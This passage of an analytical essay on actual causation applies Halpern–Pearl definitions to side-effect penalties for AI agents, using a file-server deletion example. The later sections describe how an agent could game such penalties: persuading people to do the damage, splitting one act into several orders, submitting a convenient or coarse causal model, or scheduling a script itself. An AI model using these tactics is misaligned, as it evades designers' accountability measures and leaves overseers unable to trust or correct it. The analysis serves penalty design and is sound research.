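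Under this definition, verdicts can change when a model is conservatively extended, as in the rock-throwing example. In the model with only the throws, we may delete the arrow from BT to BS. The bottle might then have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. By symmetry, so is Billy's. In the model with hit variables, we may delete the arrow from BH to BS, so Suzy's throw is still a cause. Billy's throw is no longer a cause, because making it one would require deleting the arrow from SH to BS. We may not delete that arrow alone, since SH would remain an ancestor of BS through BH. Deleting the arrow from SH to BH as well would remove an actual dependence, because Billy's rock would have hit if Suzy's had not.

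Adding variables can also create causes. In a model with only the button and the lamp, the lamp is on whether or not anyone presses the button. If the model also includes the two circuits, we may delete the arrow from the idle circuit to the lamp, and pressing the button becomes a cause. But-for causes remain causes under conservative extensions, because the original model already contains the dependence and these extensions preserve it.

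| Candidate | Added variables | Modified | Gallow | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | none | part of a joint cause | part of a joint cause | cause |
| | SH, BH | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | none | part of a joint cause | part of a joint cause | cause |
| | SH, BH | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Pressing the button | none | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
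| | C₁, C₂ | cause | cause | cause |
| | F, C₁, C₂ | cause | not a cause | cause |

Suzy's throw is the only candidate in the table with a constant verdict, and only under Beckers's definition. Changing the definition has reduced the instability but not removed it. Lee and Bareinboim's definition does not remove it either, since under it Suzy's throw is a cause only when the model includes an endogenous backup.

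### Rules for the modeller

If no definition gives the same verdict in every model, one can try to specify which models are apt for analysing causation. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys what makes a model apt, given an interpretation of its variables. Halpern and Hitchcock's criteria include correct equations, variables that one can intervene on separately, and enough values to represent the relevant possibilities.

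These criteria exclude some abuses, such as a variable for "the match alone started the fire", but they do little to prevent the instability, because the larger models are as acceptable as the smaller ones. An engineer can cut either circuit to the lamp, jam the sensor on the laboratory door, or open the guard on the factory machine, and all the equations are correct.

Gallow's requirement that an equation be able to produce every value of its variable goes further. It excludes the model with only the button and the lamp, and the laboratory model without the sensor, because each contains a constant equation. This prevents a change of verdict by excluding the models that gave the verdict "not a cause". Under the modified definition, the only verdict left for the button is then the unwanted one, that it is a cause. The requirement also doesn't prevent the change of verdict in the rock-throwing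 example, since BS = ST ∨ BT can produce both values.

Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that a model should leave out combinations of events that we are not "willing to take seriously". This might exclude the case in which the boulder rolls towards the hiker although nothing dislodged it, which is the witness that makes the boulder a cause of survival. Andreas and Günther reply that the usual witness for Suzy's throw, to which Rosenberg and Glymour also objected, breaks an equation in the same way. A modeller who excludes only one of these witnesses needs a reason other than strangeness.

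McDonald's principle of Evident Mediation, by contrast, is a rule for adding variables. It favours including BH, since Suzy's hit affects the bottle both directly and by stopping Billy's rock. With BH included, Billy's throw is not a cause under any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions. But the button also affects the lamp through the two circuits, and if the modeller includes them on the same grounds, pressing the button counts as a cause. A rule that favours detail therefore gives the right verdict on preemption but the wrong one on switches, unless the definition of causation treats the two differently.

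#### Stability as a criterion

Halpern and Hitchcock's remaining criterion is stability, meaning that a verdict deserves trust if further refinement of the model does not overturn it. Under the modified definition, every verdict that a single variable is a cause meets this criterion. Almost no verdict of non-causation would meet it if every possible conservative extension counted, so the criterion has to be limited to extensions whose equations are true of the case. One therefore needs to know a good deal about the mechanism before trusting a verdict of non-causation.

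Gallow mentions two ways to get a single answer from models that disagree. One could say that C caused E if at least one correct model gives that verdict, or only if all of them do. The first rule makes causation easy to establish and non-causation hard, and the second does the opposite. Under the second rule, Suzy's throw would not count as a cause of the shattering by itself on the modified definition, because it is part of a joint cause in the model with only the throws.

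Suppose an investigator has a full parts list, and the model with every part in it is a conservative extension of each smaller model under consideration. Under the modified definition, any single-variable cause in a smaller model is also one in the largest. If an event needs to be a cause in only one model, the investigator can therefore read all the single-variable causes off the largest model without searching the smaller ones. This settles every such verdict, but it counts the button as a cause of the light.

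A stricter rule is to fix the list of variables before anyone asks about causes, and to allow no additions. This removes the instability under every definition, but the verdicts then depend on who wrote the list. For example, under the modified definition, pressing the button is a cause if the list includes the circuits but not if it omits them.

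## What this means for penalising an AI agent for what it causes

When designers penalise an AI agent for what it causes, their choice of variables affects which plan scores highest. Designers subtract a penalty for side effects because the reward for a task usually leaves out most of the things an agent could damage along the way. They want the penalty to cover only what the agent brought about, not what people or other processes did.

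### Why a penalty needs attribution

An agent penalised for every change in its surroundings can reduce its penalty by stopping others from changing anything. Researchers call this clinginess. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found that existing penalties can give an agent an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. They divide a penalty into a baseline state, which is compared with the actual state, and a measure of how far the two differ. They trace some of the bad incentives to the baseline and others to the measure. In simulated grid worlds, they avoided both kinds by combining a version of the baseline in which the agent does nothing with a measure of how reachable other states remain.

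The baseline represents what would happen by default, so that the agent receives no penalty for it. But comparing the actual outcome with the outcome of inaction is a form of the but-for test, and it fails in the same way when there is a backup cause. If something else would have done the same damage, that damage is already in the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty for causing it.

If the baseline includes whatever people do in response to the agent, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage. The Halpern–Pearl definitions prevent this, because an agent that talks an administrator into deleting a file is still a but-for cause of the deletion. Some refinements of the definitions bring the problem back. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses normality to reproduce the legal rule on intervening acts. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob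 carelessly throws a cigarette into it, her spill is a cause of the fire, but if Bob does it maliciously, her spill is not. A penalty with this exemption would let an agent leave openings for malicious people without being penalised for the damage they do.

### Proposals that use actual causation

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, builds a test of actual causation into the reward. An agent receives 10 for camping safely and 20 for camping unsafely, and loses 100 if the forest burns. Unsafe camping burns the forest, but a pyromaniac will burn it anyway. An ordinary learning agent therefore gets −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so it learns to camp unsafely. Herlau's agent is penalised for the fire only to the extent that it hastened one of the fire's causes, and it learned to camp safely. Its estimated blame was 0.989 for the unsafe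 campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act.

The equation for this fire has the same form as the one for two rocks thrown at a bottle. The choice of definition matters here, although Herlau considers the practical differences between definitions minute. The unsafe campfire is a cause under the original definition, which Herlau uses, but only part of a joint cause under the modified one. Herlau also takes the causal model as given. If the pyromaniac's fire reached the trees first, adding variables that represent which fire burned the trees would make the campfire a non-cause under both definitions.

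Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, object that existing definitions count too many causes. Under these definitions, when a robot pushes a block across a table, every object in the room is a cause of the block's movement, because any of them could have been in the way. They instead divide the possible states into regions where the outcome depends on only some of the variables. If the robot is at position 49, the block at 50 and an obstacle at 20, the state lies in a region where the obstacle makes no difference, so the obstacle is not a cause. Their algorithm learns the regions from data, so the designer does not have to write a normality ordering by hand. But the regions are defined by the values of the model's variables, so adding a variable changes them.

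Designers usually care more about harm than about change. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, hold that an event causes harm when it causes the utility of the outcome to be lower than a default. They use a contrastive form of the modified definition, in which one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it. The refugees would have died anyway, but intuitively the drone harmed them. People may disagree about the right default, for instance over euthanasia, and Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition traces such disagreements to the choice of default.

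#### Causing an outcome and making it likely

A penalty on causing an outcome can encourage an agent to make that outcome more likely. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), gives an example with a bomb, two switches P and Q, and three detonators:

D₁ = P ∧ ¬Q

D₂ = Q ∧ ¬P

D₃ = P

B = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃

One assassin controls Q and believes that another will turn on P with probability 0.6. If he turns on Q, the probability of an explosion rises from 0.6 to 1, but the probability that his choice causes it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This is because Q does nothing if P is on, while leaving Q off helps to activate D₁. An agent penalised only for causing the explosion would therefore turn on Q, which makes the explosion certain.

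Beckers concludes that an agent should choose the action that makes the outcome least likely and, if several actions tie, the one least likely to cause it. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that another action would have done better by this standard.

The example also depends on the detonators. Without them, the model reduces to B = P ∨ Q. Turning on Q is then always a cause, or part of a cause, of the explosion, and leaving it off never is. The probability of causing the explosion is therefore 1 for turning Q on and 0 for leaving it off, instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the detonators is a conservative extension, but it changes the choice favoured by a penalty on causing the explosion from leaving Q off to turning it on.

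#### Alice and the bank

The same structure occurs in automated decisions about people. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without looking at it. With W = 1 for a woman, C = 1 for bad credit and R = 1 for a rejection, the equation R = W ∨ C fits every decision the bank makes, but her gender and her credit play the same role in it.

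Urbaniak and colleagues conclude, as most people would, that the cause was Alice's gender and not her credit. Her gender plays the role of Suzy's throw, and her credit plays the role of Billy's. To reach this verdict, they need a variable for failing a credit check, F = C ∧ ¬W, which they hold at its actual value of 0. An auditor whose data recorded only applicants and decisions would lack this variable and could not make the distinction.

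### One folder and two orders to delete it

Suppose that an AI agent is tidying a file server. One of its plans includes an order to delete a certain folder, and a scheduled script will order the same deletion whatever the agent does. Let A = 1 if the agent gives the order, S = 1 if the script does, and D = 1 if the folder is deleted. Then

D = A ∨ S

The plan with the order earns 10, and a slower plan without it earns 6. The designer subtracts 15 if the order is a cause of D = 1. The agent therefore gives the order if it will not count as a cause, since 10 is more than 6. If the order will count as a cause, the agent refrains, since 6 is more than 10 − 15 = −5.

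Now add RA = 1 if the agent's command removes the folder, and RS = 1 if the script's command does. If the script's order runs first, the equations are

RS = S

RA = A ∧ ¬RS

D = RS ∨ RA

If the agent's order runs first, they are

RA = A

RS = S ∧ ¬RA

D = RA ∨ RS

Both models are conservative extensions of the coarse one. The agent is in Billy's position if the script goes first and in Suzy's if the agent goes first. The table gives the agent's net reward for ordering the deletion, and its choice:

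| What the designer penalises | A, S and D only | Script's order first | Agent's order first |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | 10, deletes | 10, deletes | 10, deletes |
| Causes under the updated definition | −5, refrains | 10, deletes | −5, refrains |
| Single-variable causes under the modified definition | 10, deletes | 10, deletes | −5, refrains |
| Parts of causes under the modified definition | −5, refrains | 10, deletes | −5, refrains |

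An agent that knows only the coarse model faces a guaranteed penalty under the updated definition and none under the third test. If it knows the mechanism but not the timing, and assigns probability q to its own order running first, its expected penalty is 15q under both. It then orders the deletion if q is below 4/15 (about 27%).

Refraining brings no penalty in any of these models, because an order to delete the folder could never have saved it. Some other definitions can penalise restraint. On the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome, and causes can form chains. In the model where the agent's order would run first, the agent's restraint leads to RA = 0, which leads to RS = 1 and so to the deletion. The test therefore counts restraint as a cause. Restraint would then earn 6 − 15 = −9 and deleting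 −5, so the penalty would make the agent delete the folder. Beckers finds the same verdict absurd for an assassin who holds fire. He avoids it with a definition called CNESS, which also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it.

Under the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues, the designer has to choose a default before asking about causation. If the default is that the folder survives, its deletion can be a harm, and the designer then has to ask who caused it. If the default is the scheduled deletion, losing the folder is no worse than the default, so the agent gets no penalty in any of the models.

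### Degrees of responsibility

A designer could scale the penalty to the agent's degree of responsibility instead of applying it in full or not at all. Hana Chockler and Halpern defined this degree in 2004 as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that must be changed from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has degree 1/6, because five others must switch before one vote decides the result. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority has degree 1.

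In the coarse folder model, one has to change S, so the agent's degree is 1/2. The penalty is 7.5 and the net reward is 2.5, so the agent refrains. In the finer model, the degree is 0 if the script goes first. If the agent goes first, one can hold RS at its actual value of 0, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. The choice of variables can therefore double the penalty even when it does not change the verdict. If the full penalty were between 4 and 8 instead of 15, the agent would delete the folder in the coarse model and refrain in the model where its order runs first. Halpern notes that Suzy's degree, which corresponds to the agent's when the agent goes first, falls back to 1/2 if the normality ordering excludes the world in which Billy throws and misses for no apparent reason.

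Without a normality ordering, a single event has degree of responsibility 1 exactly when it has an actual-value witness. Such an event is a permanent cause, meaning that no conservative extension can stop it from being a cause. For example, a lamp switch that only selects which circuit powers the lamp gets full responsibility for the light once the model includes both circuits.

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version of the degree of responsibility for the modified definition. It is still 1/k, but k now counts the variables in the cause plus all the variables held fixed, even those held at their actual values. The agent's degree is then 1/2 both in the coarse model, where the cause is the pair of orders, and when the agent goes first, where one changes A and holds RS fixed. A degree of 1 requires a but-for cause, and conservative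 extensions never create one, so an event that was not a but-for cause never gets a degree above 1/2, however many variables someone adds.

Both versions give an agent an incentive to split its act into several. Suppose there is no script, and the agent sends four delete orders, each sufficient by itself. Each order then has degree of responsibility 1/4. If the designer bases the penalty on the most responsible order, the penalty is 3.75 and the net reward is 6.25, so the agent gets more reward by deleting than by refraining. With a single order, its net reward would have been −5. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) presents measures designed to remove this incentive. Under them, an agent cannot lower its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that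 would have to change.

They also revise the definition of causation to include variables for the information each agent bases its decisions on. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting two defects they found in existing definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure.

When the agent is unsure what will happen, Halpern uses the expected degree of responsibility, which he calls the degree of blame. If ten marksmen fire and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Beckers's measure is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of causing it. For the folder, the first term is 0 because the script will run anyway. The second term is α in the coarse model and αq in a model that includes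 the mechanism.

Urbaniak and colleagues replace the question of whether some witness exists with a weighted average over possible witnesses, which a computer can estimate by sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, this score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. Its size may still depend on how finely one models the mechanism. In a simple version, every set of other variables, excluding D, is equally likely to be held at its actual values, and the score is the share of sets for which the outcome depends on the candidate. If the agent's order runs first, the deletion depends on it when RS is held and RA is not, which is true of a quarter of the sets. Inserting one more step between RA and D halves the share, because holding that step also blocks the agent's influence. Urbaniak and colleagues let the analyst choose the weights, so the analyst would have to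 correct for this.

### The direction in which each penalty moves

The two detailed models of the folder agree about every intervention on A, S and D. Any penalty computed only from such interventions is therefore the same whichever order ran first. Any penalty that distinguishes the two cases has to use other variables, so it can change when someone adds them to the model.

There appears to be no published work that applies Halpern's stability theorems to penalties on AI agents, but for a fixed action and a fixed outcome the consequences follow directly:

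| Penalty | As conservative extensions add variables |
|---|---|
| But-for causes | stays constant |
| Single-variable causes, modified definition | can only rise |
| Updated definition, with a normality ordering that respects the equations for new variables | can only fall |
| Updated definition without normality | can rise and fall repeatedly |
| Anything that is a cause in some conservative extension | covers almost everything from the start |

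#### But-for penalties and teams of agents

A but-for penalty does not change under conservative extensions, because they preserve but-for dependence. In the folder example, it is always zero. If a second AI agent under the same penalty replaces the script, both agents can order the deletion without being penalised. Beckers considers it unacceptable for nobody to be responsible in such a case, as when every member of a firing squad knows that the others will shoot.

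Current methods for tracing failures in teams of AI agents often use the same test. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the root cause as the earliest such step. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the same step by combining a dependency graph of the whole run with counterfactual reasoning about local steps. If two agents independently delete a file that the team needs, correcting only one deletion doesn't prevent the failure, so neither deletion is a decisive error.

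*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a statistical alternative that resamples a step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. For steps that interact, it uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For the two commands to delete the folder, this method gives the agent and the script half each in all three models. This is better than giving neither any share, but it doesn't show which command removed the folder.

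The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes causal methods that go beyond single steps and follow an action's effects through the responses of other agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid attributions, and that language models seemed to do little better than chance at attributing failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The folder supports the first of these claims, because a log of orders and a log of removals can both be accurate and still support different attributions.

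#### Penalties that rise or fall

Under the modified definition, a conservative extension can add single-variable causes but not remove them. If we penalise the agent only for these causes, extending the model this way can raise the penalty but not lower it. If we also penalise the agent for parts of joint causes, the extension can lower the penalty, as it does when the added variables show that the script went first.

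By contrast, under the updated definition, with a normality ordering that respects the equations for new variables, a non-cause remains a non-cause (Corollary 6.4), so further detail can only clear the agent. This works well in the folder example. The agent is penalised in the coarse model, and after detail is added it is still penalised if its order ran first, but not if the script's did. As with Billy's throw, though, S must be in the model from the start, or the agent is never penalised.

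Penalising an agent for anything it causes in at least one conservative extension is a cautious rule, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting the folder. Adding a copy of an action, such as N = A, can make almost any action, including refraining, a cause of almost any outcome. Both of the agent's plans then incur the penalty, leaving −5 for the plan that deletes the folder and −9 for the other, so the agent chooses deletion, as it would with no penalty.

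The total penalty also depends on how many outcomes are counted. Suppose the designer applies a penalty of 15 for every variable whose value the agent's order causes under the modified definition. When the agent's order runs first, it causes RA = 1, RS = 0 and D = 1, for a total of 45. Each further variable between RA and D adds another 15, although nothing more has happened to the folder. Even a but-for penalty grows when summed this way, from 0 in the coarse model to 30 in this one, because RA and RS both depend on the agent's order.

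### When the agent chooses the model

Suppose that the agent's order did run first, and that the agent supplies the causal model used to set its penalty. If the designer penalises it for single-variable causes under the modified definition, the agent can earn 10 instead of 6 by submitting the coarse model, which leaves out two variables but contains nothing false.

Under the plain updated definition, the agent would be penalised 15 if it submitted the coarse model, so it has to add a variable to avoid the penalty. It can submit N = A ∧ ¬S and D = S ∨ N, which is also a conservative extension of the coarse model. N is an idle pathway, like the variable for the match alone in the forest fire, so the agent's order is not a cause. An auditor could reject N on the same grounds as the match variable, but an auditor who checks only whether the model predicts D correctly will accept it.

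The agent benefits from omitting detail under the modified definition and from adding a convenient variable under the updated definition. In both cases, an overseer who can add RA and RS afterwards restores the penalty, because adding them makes the agent's order a permanent cause.

The agent gains no advantage from the choice of model under a but-for penalty with a fixed outcome, but it can change the world instead. It can send the order twice, or schedule the script itself, so that no single act of its own makes a difference. The designer then has to test the agent's acts together, as one policy.

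### Remedies

Fixing the outcome variable prevents a sum of penalties from growing with the number of steps. Beckers and colleagues combine every part of the outcome into one variable so that one part does not count as an effect of another. Fixing the variable also prevents the agent from replacing "the folder is gone" with "the script's command removed the folder". But the verdict on the agent still changed across the three models of the folder, even though all three had the same outcome variable, D.

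If the designer lists all the variables before training, the agent cannot choose which ones the model includes. The designer must also fix the values each variable can take, because verdicts under the original and updated definitions depend on them, as in the example of the two companies that polluted a river.

In an environment with chance events, a complete list of variables and probabilities may not be enough to determine what the agent caused. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that different sets of equations can produce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. The designer therefore also has to choose the equations and justify them with evidence about the mechanism.

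If an agent is penalised only for permanent causes, adding variables cannot later make a penalty mistaken under the same definition. In practice, permanent causes are the single-variable causes under the modified definition. The rule does not prevent missed penalties, since the agent's order has no witness in the coarse model that holds variables at their actual values.

These remedies work best together. If the list contains the folder, both orders and both removals, and the designer penalises only permanent causes of the folder's deletion, the agent is penalised when its command removed the folder but not when the script's command did. If the list contains only the orders, a verdict of causation under the updated definition is a good reason to check the server's log for which command ran before penalising anyone.

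The combination still penalises switches. Beckers and colleagues describe an officer deciding whether to order two soldiers to shoot. One of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so one soldier kills the victim in either case. In a model with a variable for each soldier, giving the order and withholding it are both permanent causes of the death. An AI agent in the officer's place would receive the same penalty for either choice, so the penalty would not influence its decision.
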